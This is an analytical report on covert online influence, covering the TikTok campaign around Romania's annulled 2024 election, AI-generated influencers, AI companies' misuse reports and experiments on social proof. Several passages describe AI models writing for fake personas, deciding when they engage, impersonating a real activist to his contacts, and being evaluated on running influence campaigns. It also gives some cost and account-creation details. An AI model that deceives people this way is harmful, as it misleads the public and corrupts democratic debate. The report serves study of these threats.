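TikTok viewers can buy virtual coins and spend them on gifts for people broadcasting live. The recipients convert the gifts into money, and TikTok keeps 50% to 70% of what the viewer paid. A gift sent as payment for praising a candidate looks the same as a gift from a fan.

Prosecutors say that Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman, sent $879,521 in TikTok gifts between March 2024 and January 2025, and smaller sums through the payment app Revolut, to a total of 265 people. At its rates, TikTok would have kept at least half the value of the gifts, leaving the recipients at most about $440,000.

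The prosecutors treat the payments as bribes to voters. Their evidence includes messages in which one of Peșchir's contacts offered to gather at least 3,000 votes among Romanians in Germany and asked for money. But the payments continued for almost two months after the annulment, so the later ones can't have bought votes in that election. The prosecutors also allege that Georgescu knew what Peșchir intended.

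Šlerka reports that prosecutors had charged Peșchir with 265 counts of bribery by May 2025, but an article that ChainCatcher reposted says he faced no formal charge, perhaps because the case hadn't gone to trial. In that article, Peșchir calls the accusations nonsense and says he enjoys tipping TikTok creators and happens to be a fan of Georgescu.

### Volunteers on Telegram

Georgescu also had real supporters, who organised on the messaging app Telegram. Their main channel, Propagator, opened in June 2024 and had almost 8,000 subscribers at its peak. DFRLab archived much of the channel before its owners deleted the contents. According to DFRLab, the channel supplied more than 1,800 photos and videos and directed people to a separate group for each of Romania's 41 counties. In one message, supporters were asked for no more than 30 minutes a day, enough to make two posts and share them on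 three or four networks.

Moderators repeatedly told the volunteers to add their own titles, music or effects before posting. This made copies of the same clip look like independent work and harder for a platform to treat as spam. Supporters also wrote Georgescu's name under videos by celebrities, news outlets and rival candidates. TikTok's search bar then suggested his name to people watching videos that weren't about him. A screenshot from the account of Elena Lasconi, his opponent in the planned runoff, shows his name as a suggested search.

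As with the organised hashtags in India, most of these people probably meant what they posted. G4 Media found a message promising money to committed helpers, but the same account also wrote that nobody had ever received any. DFRLab points out that coordination of this kind isn't inherently illegal.

### The network of 27,217 accounts

The best evidence of fake engagement comes from TikTok itself. TikTok (2024) reported several covert networks that had promoted Romanian candidates or parties:

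| Promoted | Accounts | Followers | Operated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgescu | 78 | 1,781 | Romania |
| Mircea Geoană, independent | 12 | 1,704 | Romania |
| Nicolae Ciucă and PNL | 21 | 123 | Romania |
| Iurie Ciocan and the Social Democrats | 68 | 2 | Moldova |
| AUR and, to a smaller extent, Georgescu | 27,217 | about 3 each | Turkey |

TikTok initially found 4,453 accounts in the largest network and later banned 22,764 more. It concluded that someone had paid an engagement seller to post comments from these accounts, but it didn't know who. News reports often call this Georgescu's network, but TikTok said the accounts mainly promoted AUR. Several of his rivals also had fake supporters, though far fewer.

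The network could have had influence despite its low follower counts. An account with three followers can't spread a video by itself, but if it comments on a popular video, that video's audience may see the comment. Prosecutors describe a network of more than 20,000 accounts, also controlled from Turkey, that posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, about 100 per account. This network may overlap with the first. Prosecutors describe another 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote.

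TikTok acted too late to affect the first round. Soon after that round, the company said it had found no evidence of a recent covert operation around the election, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*. It announced the first removals from the largest network on 17 December, more than three weeks after the vote.

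### How much of the interest was real?

Georgescu's TikTok following grew from about 20,000 to more than 540,000 in November 2024, although he posted 29% fewer videos than in October. DFRLab examined several of his videos and found bursts of shares at regular intervals, and likes that rose without a matching rise in views. These patterns suggest automation, but the researchers relied on an outside analytics tool and couldn't see which accounts were responsible.

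An experiment by the Romanian news site Recorder showed that automation could have worked. An entrepreneur invented a politician, pushed a video about him to a million views in an hour, and used fake comments and likes to get TikTok's search bar to recommend him. The search suggestion is the more interesting result because real users could see it, while the views may have been fake.

The most quoted measure of Georgescu's reach is much less useful. His 12 main hashtags had 1.4 billion views, though Romania has only 19 million people. The total includes views from abroad, and it may count a view more than once if the video has several of the hashtags. It also seems to include some views from after the first round, when he was international news. The same hashtags gained another 1.7 billion views between 6 December and late January, after the election was annulled.

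The campaign group Global Witness provides better evidence about what people saw. It commissioned a survey of Romanian TikTok users aged 18 to 35, in which 73% said they had seen content about Georgescu often or very often, whether or not they followed him. Global Witness also tested TikTok's "For You" feed and found that it strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, cautions that ordinary users' behaviour may have caused some of the difference. The test also can't measure amplification, because it has no alternative ranking for comparison.

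Šlerka thinks Georgescu succeeded mainly because he united dissatisfied young people and Romanians who had left the country. In a 2024 survey, up to 90% of Romanians aged 18 to 35 considered politicians dishonest, and 67% were thinking of emigrating. This discontent explains why an outsider could do well, but not why Georgescu in particular rose so quickly in November. Views of his videos rose by 52 million in the week from 18 November, but the timing doesn't show whether the videos won over late-deciding voters or people who were already turning to him watched more of them.

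TikTok could reduce the uncertainty by showing how many views came from accounts it later banned and how its feed treated the fake comments. Goanta and colleagues note that journalists had to collect data from outside the platform, and that the intelligence agencies didn't make clear how they had investigated.

### Did Russia direct the campaign?

The intelligence documents suggested that a foreign state was involved, and Romanian authorities named Russia. But according to DFRLab, the agencies gave no concrete evidence, and by mid-December 2024 nobody had found ties between the campaign and Russian-affiliated groups. Šlerka wrote in May 2025 that Russian influence remained unproven.

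Much of the public evidence of Russian involvement is circumstantial. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* reports that Romanian authorities and many people in civil society saw similarities with Kremlin influence operations. But others can copy those methods, and engagement sellers work for many customers. Leaked investigation files show that one network's accounts used addresses from the Russian email service Rambler, but the seller may have chosen Rambler only because its addresses were easy to create in bulk. Russia may still have been involved, but the evidence of covert promotion is much stronger than the evidence about who directed it.

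### Was the annulment justified?

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, set out general standards for annulling elections but declined to judge the Romanian decision. Under these standards, a court should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, when irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It needn't prove that the irregularities changed the outcome, which would be too much to require. But a court that acts on its own initiative, as Romania's did, must explain what evidence it relies on and why it believes the outcome may have been affected.

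The Venice Commission also recommended that courts shouldn't base such decisions solely on classified intelligence, according to Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025). The Romanian documents were public by the time of the ruling, but Gabriel Elefteriu of the think tank Council on Geostrategy told Brussels Signal (2025) that they contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference and no credible links between Georgescu and Russia.

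The court also found that breaches of campaign and financing rules had distorted the vote and denied the candidates equal opportunities, so the ruling didn't depend entirely on Russia. If others secretly paid to promote a candidate who declared no spending, that is a serious complaint whatever their nationality. The Venice Commission accepts that gross violations of campaign rules can justify annulment in extreme cases, because the rules would otherwise lose their force.

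The court's reasoning is weakest on whether the violations affected the result. The Venice Commission lists Romania among the countries that appear to require a court to find it more likely than not that they did. According to Šlerka, the judges didn't examine how the operation influenced TikTok's algorithm or the voting. They may have been right that the contest was unfair, but they didn't show that Georgescu would have done worse in a fair one. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in March 2025 without resolving the question, because it held that the relevant right to free elections covers legislatures and not the presidency.

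### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission asked TikTok for information on 29 November 2024, ordered it to preserve its data on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December. The case is about whether TikTok managed the risks to the election properly, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. It covers manipulation of the recommendation system, TikTok's handling of paid political content, and whether its precautions suited Romania's language and circumstances. The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

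In January 2026 the European Commission was still "collecting facts and data" in its investigation of TikTok, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the pace unacceptably slow (Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026)). In October a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that officials were still requesting information from TikTok, according to Costache's *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024* ("The European Commission continues its investigation of TikTok") (2026).

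On 6 November 2026, EU regulators accused TikTok of breaking European rules through the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommendations (Sîrbu (2026), in *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*, "EU accuses TikTok over the rabbit-hole effect"). This accusation appears to be separate from the Romanian case. At about the same time, Veridica's television programme *Breaking Fake News* reported that the election investigation had not yet produced a result, nearly two years after it began.

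## What has generative AI changed?

Generative AI has made it cheaper to produce text, images, voices and video, which campaigns used to pay writers, models and actors to make. It can also give invented people faces and life stories, hold conversations from their accounts, and control when each account likes, comments or stays silent. Investigators have found campaigns that use AI for each of these purposes. There is much less evidence that AI can run a whole campaign by itself, or that it makes campaigns more persuasive.

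### Cheaper posts and videos

In their 2025 experiment, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested how much of a campaign they could automate. Their system wrote posts, made pictures and short videos of one invented character, and published them through fake accounts on every platform in the test. Once set up, it ran without human help. Ten euros paid for hundreds of videos or thousands of images.

The researchers had more trouble automating account creation. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts created automatically, and the software couldn't complete VKontakte's registration process. X and Instagram usually required solving a puzzle, which a paid service could do, while TikTok and YouTube didn't require one.

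Cheap AI video could make a volume campaign much less expensive. In the earlier example, 833 videos at $30 each cost about $25,000 and had an 81% chance of producing at least one hit. Suppose an AI video costs 5 cents (200 videos for €10), but viewers like AI videos less, so only one in 5,000 becomes a hit instead of one in 500. The campaign would need ten times as many videos for the same chance of success, but all 8,330 would cost only about €420. This estimate leaves out the accounts and phones needed to post them, and videos made by one system may be especially likely to fail together.

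Text costs even less to produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several campaigns that used the company's Claude models to mass-produce it. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and promoted them with more than 250 commenting accounts on X. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In Kenya, a marketer had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, many praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The marketer used the same template to advertise shops.

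### Doublespeed's invented influencers

Doublespeed, a Silicon Valley startup, promotes its clients' products through social media accounts of invented people. It received $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its chief executive, Zuhair Lakhani, announced the company on 28 October 2025 as a venture-backed bot farm, according to 商傳媒's *矽谷新創擁抱虛無主義 AI農場成社群行銷新常態* (2026) ("Silicon Valley startups embrace nihilism").

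Three days later, a hacker told the company about a security flaw. He still had access in December, when the technology news site 404 Media reported the breach. He had found about 1,100 smartphones and a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. 404 Media found that around 200 of the accounts were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were adverts. The rest may have been building an ordinary-looking history before advertising, or may never have advertised at all.

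The products included language apps, dating apps and a Bible app. "Chloe Davis", a middle-aged woman, discussed her aches and pains in almost 200 slideshows, each ending with a picture of the same brand of massage roller. Another account belonged to a supposed student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who complained that the supplements industry was a scam while holding up a bottle of supplements. The writing on the bottle was gibberish, as often happens in AI-generated pictures. One account promoted Playkit, an agency that pays real people to do this kind of work.

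When 404 Media showed TikTok some of the accounts, TikTok labelled them as AI-generated, as its rules require for realistic-looking people. Viewers could then see that Chloe Davis wasn't real, but not that a company was using her to sell massage rollers. Reddit said that Doublespeed's service would break Reddit's rules if it expanded there. Futurism's *Phone Phreaks* pointed out that undisclosed adverts also violate US Federal Trade Commission regulations, but no regulator seems to have taken public action against the company.

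Doublespeed suffered at least one more breach in 2026, apparently in April, according to the software vendor Penligent. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm, Tries to Post Memes* reports that the intruder tried to make the invented influencers call Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist". When a firm controls hundreds of accounts from one system, an intruder who breaks into that system can control them too.

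The breaches showed what Doublespeed does but not how well it works. Lakhani has said that 15 of its accounts got one client 4.7 million views in under four weeks, as *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reports. That is an average of more than 300,000 views per account, but companies usually advertise their best results. By July 2026, Doublespeed claimed that about 6,000 businesses were waiting to use it, although its accounts still needed human help.

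Established brands have also experimented with invented influencers. The OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises investigations into British brands that promote products this way without telling viewers. Non-disclosure agreements stop the people who make the content from talking about it.

Some invented people offer political commentary. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) identified more than 300 accounts and channels with recurring AI personas or deepfakes (AI imitations of real people) that posed as experts on world affairs. One persona appeared on 154 channels, often in videos about gold and silver, and became a meme. Much of the commentary was factual, though criticism of the West and praise of China recurred. The researchers couldn't identify the operators but thought some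 may simply have wanted advertising money. Most of the YouTube videos were labelled as AI, but they still attracted subscribers who left comments and questions. YouTube later removed over 200 of the channels.

### AI "doctors" on TikTok Shop

The fake student was holding supplements from a brand called Rosabella. In February 2026 a competitor, Humann, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* examines the case. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and adverts, many of which used AI-generated "doctors" to exaggerate what the products could do. Viewers could buy the supplements through a link in the video, and the video's creator earned a commission.

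One of these video makers, Harry Chang, explained on YouTube how he had taken a script from another account and had an AI-generated woman deliver it on a stage. The video got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and he said it earned him $67,420. Chang likes to sell health products to older Americans, and he recommends using characters of about the customers' age because they seem relatable. According to a promotional video under the name of Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, the company paid its creators over $400,000 in one month. These figures are hard to check, and people who recruit or teach others to make such videos have a reason to exaggerate them.

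An invented doctor is potentially more dangerous than an invented customer, especially to someone who takes a supplement instead of seeing a real doctor. Both can mislead viewers about how many people like a product, but the doctor also claims medical knowledge that most viewers can't test.

Ambrosia replies that Humann has produced no facts showing that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what others posted. Humann says Ambrosia coached the video makers in a private Discord channel. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it didn't promote its products with AI-generated accounts, but its LinkedIn page has advertised for video editors who could make ten AI videos a day. It isn't clear whether a competitor can win a case like this. Commissions make responsibility harder to prove, because a brand can profit from thousands of videos without ordering any particular one.

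### Accounts that hold conversations

Fake accounts can reach a popular post's audience by commenting under it, as some tried to do in Romania. For the NATO centre's 2025 study, Cyabra, which sells tools for detecting fake accounts, compared networks of such accounts from 2018 to 2023 with newer ones. The newer accounts interacted less with one another and more with popular real accounts. They also used fewer hashtags, and their comments suited the posts.

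Cyabra's main example is the online discussion after Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra classified about 800 of the 3,622 profiles it examined (22%) as fake. Many had Polish-sounding names and AI-generated pictures, and they played down the incident or shifted blame away from Russia.

The change in behaviour is plausible, but Cyabra found it with its own software and had its own analysts check it. It is also hard to know how much of the change is due to AI. A person with good Polish could write the same comments, though AI makes it possible to write hundreds of them in several languages.

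Fake accounts can also influence real creators by posing as their fans. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that pretended to be Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. If this works, the influencer's followers receive a sincere message from a real person, so they have nothing fake to notice.

The most elaborate conversations in Anthropic's 2026 report took place on Telegram. People whom the company linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, cloned a real activist's account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then used it to discuss politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts never realised they were talking to an impostor. The case shows that AI can impersonate a particular person well enough to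 keep a conversation going, but it doesn't show whether the conversations changed anybody's mind.

### Software that decides when to engage

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. The business ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X, each with its own political leanings. Claude wrote their comments and also decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025), the accounts replied with humour when accused of being bots.

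Ignoring a post can be as useful as commenting on one. An account that likes what its supposed neighbours like is harder to spot than one that likes everything a client publishes and nothing else. It can also better mislead a recommendation system, as the fake runners did in the protein powder example. Before AI, someone had to make these choices by hand or write crude rules for them.

The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but this isn't strong evidence of failure, because the operator wanted steady engagement with moderate political views, not hits. Anthropic could see what Claude decided but not how Facebook's and X's ranking systems responded.

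Other operators use AI to build software that works in a more traditional way. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to help build a platform for influencing Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X and profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform could set the number of artificial views for each target, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account. The company marketed the platform as "military-grade", but a million views on X cost about €64 from an ordinary engagement seller in 2025.

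AI companies also test whether their models could do more of this work unaided. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises Anthropic's evaluation of a model called Mythos Preview on two influence-campaign scenarios, each with 70 criteria for success. The model did better than earlier ones but couldn't manage a network of personas effectively by itself. It also needed substantial human direction for most steps, though newer models may need less. The fully trained version refused both tasks from the start, so the results show what someone could do with a version that lacked this safety training.

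### The warning about AI swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* about what might happen if these abilities were combined. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's responses as they arrive, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. One operator could run thousands of them, test many versions of a message and keep using the ones that worked.

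Much of the researchers' concern is about false agreement. A group's judgement can be better than that of its members, but only if they judge independently. Suppose 15 people each have a 60% chance of being right. If they decide separately, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. If 14 of them repeat what the first one says, the group will be right only 60% of the time, though it will look unanimous. If one operator controls all 15 accounts, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

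Older networks of fake accounts also imitate agreement, but their repeated text often exposes them. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to vary the style of their comments, post at irregular times and adapt to the community they are targeting. They also expect swarms to harass journalists and politicians, and to fill the web with material that future AI models will learn from. They say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward, and that people may respond by becoming more sceptical or relying more on established news outlets.

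The paper is mostly a forecast. The network that Anthropic found in 2025 had lasting personas, shared objectives and accounts on two platforms, but nothing in Anthropic's account shows that the network revised its own strategy without the operator. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, concludes that the components of swarms are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous networks are widely used.

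### Is content or attention the bottleneck?

Schroeder and colleagues report that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this partly reflects the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the agency may already have had enough content and lacked an audience outside that 1%, in which case writing more posts wouldn't have helped.

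The AI companies' reports mostly support the sceptic. Anthropic and OpenAI rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, to Six. These are some of Anthropic's ratings from September 2026:

| Campaign | What Claude helped to produce | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
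| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Material for about 300 fake influencers, and speeches for the UN | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines and stories for videos | Three |
| French agency's fake news sites | Articles | Two |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysia | Software and fake news | Two |
| Kenyan marketer | Batches of tweets | One |

Even a Category Three campaign may not reach a large audience. In the Bangladesh case, Anthropic saw matching videos on several platforms but no evidence that they had spread further. The campaign in the Central African Republic ranked highest because a radio station broadcast its content every day. Across its cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

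OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign, exposed in August 2026, that built up a supposed community of experts in Israel but appears to have reached only small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, describes a more successful one, in which Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category Five. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Local employees did much of the centre's research, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The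 highest-rated operation therefore depended a good deal on human staff and a credible front.

But these companies see an unusual sample of campaigns. They often ban an operator before the campaign has time to find an audience. They also can't see campaigns whose operators run freely downloadable models on their own computers, so an operator who has already built a following with such a model would never appear in their reports.

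Commercial videos also seem to do better than political text. The fake speaker who sold supplements reached 1.3 million views, and Doublespeed claims millions of views for a handful of accounts. One likely reason is that TikTok's ranked feed suits campaigns that post many videos, and AI makes it cheap to replace the ones that fail. Changing how a country votes is also harder than selling beetroot powder to a small fraction of viewers.

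This advantage may not last. People have only so many hours to watch videos, so if the 6,000 businesses on Doublespeed's supposed waiting list all start flooding the same feeds, each video's chance of becoming a hit will fall.

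## Do these campaigns change what people think, buy or vote for?

People who see a campaign may not be convinced by it, and those who are convinced may not act on it, so view counts don't measure its effect on opinions or behavior. As an invented example, suppose a million people see a video praising a candidate. If 1% of them come to like her more, and 5% of that group change their vote as a result, the video wins 500 votes.

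Campaigns can also change behaviour without changing beliefs. Someone may buy a cryptocurrency they consider worthless because they expect others to buy it too. An election-day reminder may get someone to vote for the party they always preferred. Evidence about any one of reach, belief or behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

A post can reach many people without influencing them. In Canada, 1,097 political influencers produced 51% of the posts by the influencers, politicians and news outlets in *Power shift* (Media Ecosystem Observatory, 2025), and received 62% of the likes. Their posts averaged about 199 likes, compared with 167 for politicians and 112 for news outlets. The report concludes that influence is moving from institutions to individuals. But many of the likes probably came from people who already agreed, and some may have come from engagement sellers.

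The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide at random who sees what. Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether a candidate's videos won people over or her existing supporters chose to watch them.

### Songs with visible download counts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the classic experiment on social proof. The researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could compare how popular the same songs became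 in each.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. Four songs with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, for example, would have a coefficient of 0.45. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who couldn't see the counts.

The winners also differed from one world to another. The best songs, judged by how they did when nobody saw any counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

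A second version listed the songs in order of popularity, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Some of this increase may have come from the order itself, since people tend to try whatever is at the top of a list.

These counts were genuine, but Salganik and Watts's *Leading the Herd Astray* tested false ones by displaying the reverse of the songs' true popularity in a similar market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although this didn't hold for the market as a whole. This is good evidence that a purchased count can change behaviour, because the researchers falsified counts much as an engagement seller does.

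But people are easy to influence when they choose free songs by unknown bands, because they risk no money and know little about the songs beyond how popular they are. Someone choosing a €900 sofa can compare prices, read reviews and sit on it. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where publicity and press coverage add to it. However, real buyers may have learned to distrust popularity figures.

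### A friend's name under an advert

Facebook tested social proof on a much larger scale in 2011. *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues, 2012) reports two experiments with adverts that named friends of the viewer who had liked the advertiser's page. The researchers all worked for Facebook, so they had data that outsiders couldn't get, but their employer also sold the adverts.

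The first experiment covered 23 million users and varied how many friends' names appeared. When a viewer had two friends who liked the page, naming both instead of one raised clicks by 10.3% and likes by 10.5%.

The second experiment involved 5.7 million users. A line of small grey text under the advert showed either the name of one friend who liked the page or the total number of people who liked it. For viewers with one such friend, showing the friend's name raised clicks by 5.2% and likes by 10.3%. The effect was larger when the viewer and the friend communicated often.

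These are relative increases, so if 1,000 of a million viewers would have clicked anyway, a 5.2% increase adds 52 clicks. Bakshy and colleagues didn't measure purchases, and a person who clicks "like" on a shoe company's page may never buy its shoes.

The experiments also show that an advertiser could easily overestimate social influence. People with three friends who liked a page were more likely to respond than people with one, even when the advert named only one friend in both cases. One reason is that friends tend to have similar tastes. Without random assignment, an advertiser might credit the friends' names with sales that shared tastes would have produced anyway.

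An engagement seller can raise the total number of likes but usually can't add likes from the viewer's own friends unless it has hijacked their accounts. The second experiment suggests that the total is a weaker signal than likes from friends. It didn't test whether a large total works better than a small one, which is the comparison that matters to someone buying likes.

### Friends and turnout

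In the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers tested get-out-the-vote messages on 61 million Facebook users. They estimated that the messages directly led about 60,000 people to vote and led another 280,000 to vote through close friends. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election.

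This time the researchers separated two kinds of message. One was a banner at the top of the feed with a reminder to vote, a link for finding a polling place, an "I'm a voter" button and the names of up to four friends who had pressed it. The other was an ordinary feed item reporting that a friend had voted. The researchers then checked public records for 15 million of the users to see whether they had really voted.

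| Comparison | Estimated change in turnout, in percentage points | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Banner and feed items, compared with neither | +0.24 | Yes |
| Banner | +0.12 | No |
| Feed items | +0.10 | No |
| Each close friend who was assigned the banner | +0.10 | Yes |
| Each close friend who was assigned feed items | +0.01 | No |

From these estimates, Jones and colleagues calculate that the experiment added about 90,000 voters directly and 180,000 through close friends, but the true numbers could be quite different. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.24-point effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44, which by the same calculation means 11,000 to 160,000 direct votes. Before the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the difference was 0.17 points and could have been due to chance.

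An undercover campaign could imitate the feed items more easily than the banner, but the items had no clear effect by themselves. The banner was also openly official and asked people to do something most of them already approved of. Persuading people to vote for a different candidate is harder, and the experiment didn't test that.

### What coordination adds to reach

Organisers work hard to get a hashtag onto a trending list because they expect the list to bring in new people. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does, using 418 of the fake Turkish trends and the 75 Indian hashtag campaigns described earlier. These hashtags suited the test because no outside event was prompting people to post about them, and the researchers could identify and exclude the organisers' own posts. Most trends are less suitable because an event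 such as a cup final fills Twitter with posts whether or not its hashtag is on the list.

They then divided the remaining users into two groups. If a user followed someone who had already posted the hashtag, they assumed the user had found it that way. Otherwise, they assumed the user had found it on the trending list.

Within five minutes of a hashtag reaching the trending list, tweets credited to the list rose by 60% to 130%. That was only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect soon faded. Even if it had lasted an hour, the 60 extra tweets would have been about 1% of the 5,268 tweets in the median Indian campaign. In Turkey, reaching the top ten added only about 4% more tweets, which may have been chance.

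The real effect is probably somewhat larger. Once the BJP's official account posted a hashtag, for example, the method stopped crediting the list with any of the account's millions of followers, even those who never saw the post. The method also counts only people who tweeted. Betting sites buy trends to get clicks on their links, and people who click without tweeting aren't included in the figures.

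People who seemed to have found a hashtag through the list were less active and had fewer followers than people who had found it through accounts they followed. But in India they exposed about 40% of their followers to it, compared with 20% for the other group. For a party whose usual posts mostly reach its own supporters, this may matter more than the extra tweets.

Coordinated accounts can also spread a post by reposting it themselves. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do this by reconstructing how 49,331 tweets about the 2019 UK election spread. It compared the number of ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account with the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the chain. If two coordinated accounts passed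 a post to four ordinary users, and the two best-placed accounts could have passed it to ten, the campaign achieved 40% of its potential.

The coordinated accounts in the UK had little influence by this measure, though some may have belonged to sincere activists. State-backed campaigns in other countries varied widely, and a few had accounts placed at least as well as the most central users in their networks. The result for state-backed campaigns comes from a simulation in which every repost link was equally likely to carry a message, so it shows which campaigns were well placed to spread a message, but not how many people they convinced.

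### Russian accounts and the 2016 election

The Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign is one of the few covert campaigns for which researchers have matched what people could have seen with how they voted. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues used surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users from before and during the 2016 election campaign, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected the posts from every account these people followed, to find out which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds.

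The researchers estimate that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But in the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average is misleading, because 10% of respondents accounted for 98% of the exposure and most got none in a typical week. Strong Republicans got about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the Russian posts mainly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

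Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. The study's central estimate is that exposure reduced the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78 points.

They compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin. The top of the range is about as large as that margin, but the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Clinton to Trump, the margin among all voters would have changed by about a third of a point (0.78 × 2 × 0.21), too little to decide the state. This assumes that Wisconsin resembled the rest of the country and that Twitter users were as likely to vote as anyone else. Clinton would also have needed to win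 other states to win the election.

The study wasn't an experiment, so people who followed accounts that shared Russian posts may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. It also covered only Twitter, not Facebook or the release of hacked emails.

A null result also depends on how small an effect the researchers could detect. For nearly all the questions about issues and polarisation, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, 0.2 standard deviations would be six points. The original researchers could easily have missed an effect half that size, which is about what later research found for social media creators.

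### Five months with the same creators

For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. They encouraged some participants to follow five progressive political commentators from August to December. They encouraged others to follow five mostly apolitical creators who sometimes made videos about policy, or five who avoided politics altogether. A control group received no recommendations.

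To make sure that people watched, the researchers offered some participants $20 for passing each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. These participants watched 11 to 15 videos per creator on average, and the main findings are about them:

- **Policy views.** Both progressive groups moved to the left. Around the time of the election, they differed by about 0.1 standard deviations from people who followed the non-political creators.
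- **Donations.** In January, both groups were about ten percentage points more likely to choose liberal causes over conservative ones when given money to donate.
- **Votes.** People who followed the political commentators were several percentage points more likely to say that they had voted for Kamala Harris.
- **Participation.** None of the groups became noticeably more likely to vote, protest or take part in politics in other ways.

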